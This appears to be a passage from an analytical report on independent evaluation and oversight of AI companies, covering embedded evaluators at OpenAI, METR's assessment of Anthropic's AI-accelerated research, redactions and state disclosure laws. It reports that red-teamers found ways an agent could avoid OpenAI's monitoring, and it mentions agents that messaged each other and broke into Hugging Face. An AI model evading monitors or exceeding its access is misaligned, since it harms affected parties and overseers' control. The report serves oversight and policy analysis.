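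- Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, is sending six people for four months. They will look for signs that models have tried to subvert OpenAI's safeguards, or that training encouraged them to.
- METR will examine misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing the tests OpenAI uses to detect problems such as deception.
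- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training.

Goodfire will mainly report to OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this looks more like contract work than an evaluation, though he welcomes the program as a whole. METR has the most freedom to investigate, because it can set its own priorities within the chosen training run and look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed.

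METR had already found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) reports that two researchers tested the monitoring for three weeks and found several ways an agent could avoid it. They also learned that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the testing began. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for its most capable models, though the Hugging Face attack may have prompted this more than METR did. A safety committee could use findings like these because they identify what the company's monitoring missed.

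#### Limits on access and publication

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

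Apollo's staff can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance, though they can ask OpenAI to approve more. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee therefore can't easily use Apollo to report a problem without management's knowledge.

Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that somebody switched off a monitor during a test. Apollo could look for the gap in the records or ask OpenAI for a statement. If the records are unclear and OpenAI declines, Apollo can publish that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it can't publish what the engineer said. The rule does have a sensible purpose, because an evaluator could otherwise repeat the mistake OpenAI's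 directors made in 2023, when they relied partly on unchecked secondhand claims in dismissing Altman.

OpenAI can ask assessors to delay publication and remove confidential information, but it can't ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavorable.

Transluce has published the most complete terms of the four, so the next table compares them with METR's arrangement at Anthropic. The entry on payment for METR refers to the assessment of Anthropic that METR carried out from August to October 2026.

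| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What evaluators may see | Internal tools and systems, much as Anthropic's own risk staff do | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
| Length | Meant to be ongoing | Six weeks, with a fuller assessment intended for early 2027 |
| What they may publish | Their risk assessments, without a company veto | A report on released models only |
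| What the company may redact | Narrow categories of sensitive information | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Payment | None, but free use of Anthropic's models | None, but OpenAI covers the cost of computing |
| Overseer promised the unredacted findings | Apparently none | The Safety and Security Committee |

The last row matters most to an overseer. Transluce will give its complete findings to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee and can take disputes about access or redactions there. Transluce can't publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which included the main model behind the Hugging Face attack. The committee could therefore learn about dangers that the public won't be able to read about.

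OpenAI approves each staff member Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish a list of what it requested and what OpenAI refused. That list could help the committee even if its directors never see the refused material, because they would know what to ask for.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

AI companies increasingly use their models to help build the next ones. If this speeds up research enough, models could become dangerous faster than anyone can develop safeguards. Anthropic's safety policy therefore sets a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, and the company discusses in its risk reports how close it is to that threshold.

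In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up the company's work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but it also thought it plausible that the overall figure was above two. From other figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

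The public wording fairly summarized the central estimate but left out most of the uncertainty. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company's estimate is 1.9 and the error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3. The true figure then has about a 37% chance of being above two. An overseer that wanted extra safeguards whenever this chance exceeded 25% would act if it saw the full estimate, but might do nothing if it read only "not yet".

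#### What METR found

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the question at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main estimate, based on a combined score from many tests, was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3.

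METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. On a simple reading, AI would then account for 0.7 of the 0.9 increase, and without it Anthropic would be improving its models only about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR stressed how uncertain this was.

On November 5 METR published its assessment together with its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it found that the August report had understated the acceleration, and thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

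#### What the public report left out

An overseer who read only the public report would not have known how close Anthropic's own estimate was to two, or that the company thought it might be higher. The overseer also could not easily have discovered the acceleration from released models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the scores of public models could still be read as steady progress with one sudden jump. The scores of Anthropic's internal models make that reading much harder to defend.

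Anthropic's trustees may have known more than this, because the company has shared risk evidence with them before and they could have asked for the private version. If they read it, they already knew about Anthropic's doubts, and METR gave them a second judgment of mostly the same evidence.

An earlier METR review shows that a second judgment is still useful. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the same part of Anthropic's February risk report, which concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR thought the report's evidence didn't adequately support this. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed with the conclusion because other evidence had appeared since the model's release, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public report. A trustee who read only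 the survey summary could not have noticed the miscounted answer. But the review came out too late to inform the decision to release the model.

Most of METR's data came from Anthropic, which makes METR a less independent source. Suppose a company misses 10 dangers because it misjudges its evidence on 5 and never collects evidence on the other 5. If an evaluator only rereads the company's files and catches 80% of the misjudgments, it will find 4 of the dangers and miss 6. To find the rest, evaluators have to run their own tests, which Transluce and METR can do to some extent at OpenAI.

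#### Anthropic's announcement five days later

On November 10 Anthropic announced in an amended S-1 filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The threshold applies whether the company observes the acceleration or expects it. Anthropic said it was relying on its overall rate of progress and on "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current ones.

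METR may have influenced this decision, but the order of events doesn't establish that it did. Anthropic already had the data METR used, and Amodei had warned in September that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. The company was also about to sell shares to the public, which gave it a legal reason to disclose known risks. Its stated grounds also differed from METR's, because METR had measured acceleration that had already happened.

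The five-day gap isn't informative either, because Anthropic must have seen METR's findings before November 5 to decide what to redact. We would need to know what Anthropic had planned to announce before it saw the findings.

### What the redactions removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative for those conclusions. This right was broader than the narrow redactions Anthropic described in October, perhaps because METR had started the work two months earlier.

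METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. This partly solves the problem in Milgrom's disclosure model, where a buyer can't draw conclusions from silence without knowing what evidence exists. But readers still can't check whether METR interpreted the hidden evidence correctly, and METR acknowledged that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

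Some outside assessments are less heavily redacted. Earlier in 2026, METR studied the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Assessments that cover several companies could also give overseers a comparison they can't get from their own company's staff.

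Anthropic said it redacted information from the November assessment that could help other developers move faster. That justifies withholding the information from competitors, but not from Anthropic's own trustees. The trustees' right to request information seems broad enough to cover the unredacted assessment, and METR's staff could explain the technical parts. Nobody has said publicly whether the trustees asked for it. If they read only the published version, METR gave them a second opinion but very little of the evidence they would need to judge it.

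### Information the law requires

An AI company can decline to extend an evaluator's access, but it can't opt out of legal requirements. Congress could subpoena the unredacted METR assessment, as Mowshowitz suggests, but the assessment would go to legislators and might not reach the trustees. Several state laws create more regular sources of information.

Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). An overseer could read the audit every year without first having to notice a problem. Neither Anthropic's trust nor OpenAI's committee can currently count on such a report. The overseer would learn less if the auditor checked only whether the company followed its own safety rules, because a company with weak rules could pass. If companies choose and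 pay their auditors, they may also favor lenient ones, as Gujarat's factories seem to have done.

California already requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York will require reports within 72 hours from January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). These reports go to the state, but an overseer can ask for a copy. Because of the deadlines, the company has to commit to a written account before it knows how the investigation will turn out.

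Incident reports would probably have done little to prevent the Hugging Face attack. On July 20, 2026, OpenAI connected its agents with the break-in. A 72-hour deadline counted from that day would have fallen on July 23 and a 15-day deadline on August 4, well after the damage. The committee needed to hear about the message board in May or June, when it wasn't obvious that anyone had to report it. California's law, as enacted in 2025, mostly defines critical incidents as events that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm. It also covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk.

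Whistleblower protections could give an overseer earlier warning, because an employee can raise a concern before the company has decided whether it is serious. California's law forbids retaliation against employees who report certain serious dangers and requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal channel. The company must share these reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except those whom a report accuses.

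At OpenAI, the reports would reach the members of the safety committee who also sit on the company's board. At Anthropic, they would reach the directors the trust elected, but the trustees would hear of them only if someone passed them on. The protections mainly cover employees whose job is to assess or manage these risks, so an engineer on another team who noticed something strange might have less protection. A quarterly report could also arrive too late, since OpenAI's agents went from leaving each other messages to breaking into Hugging Face in less than two months.
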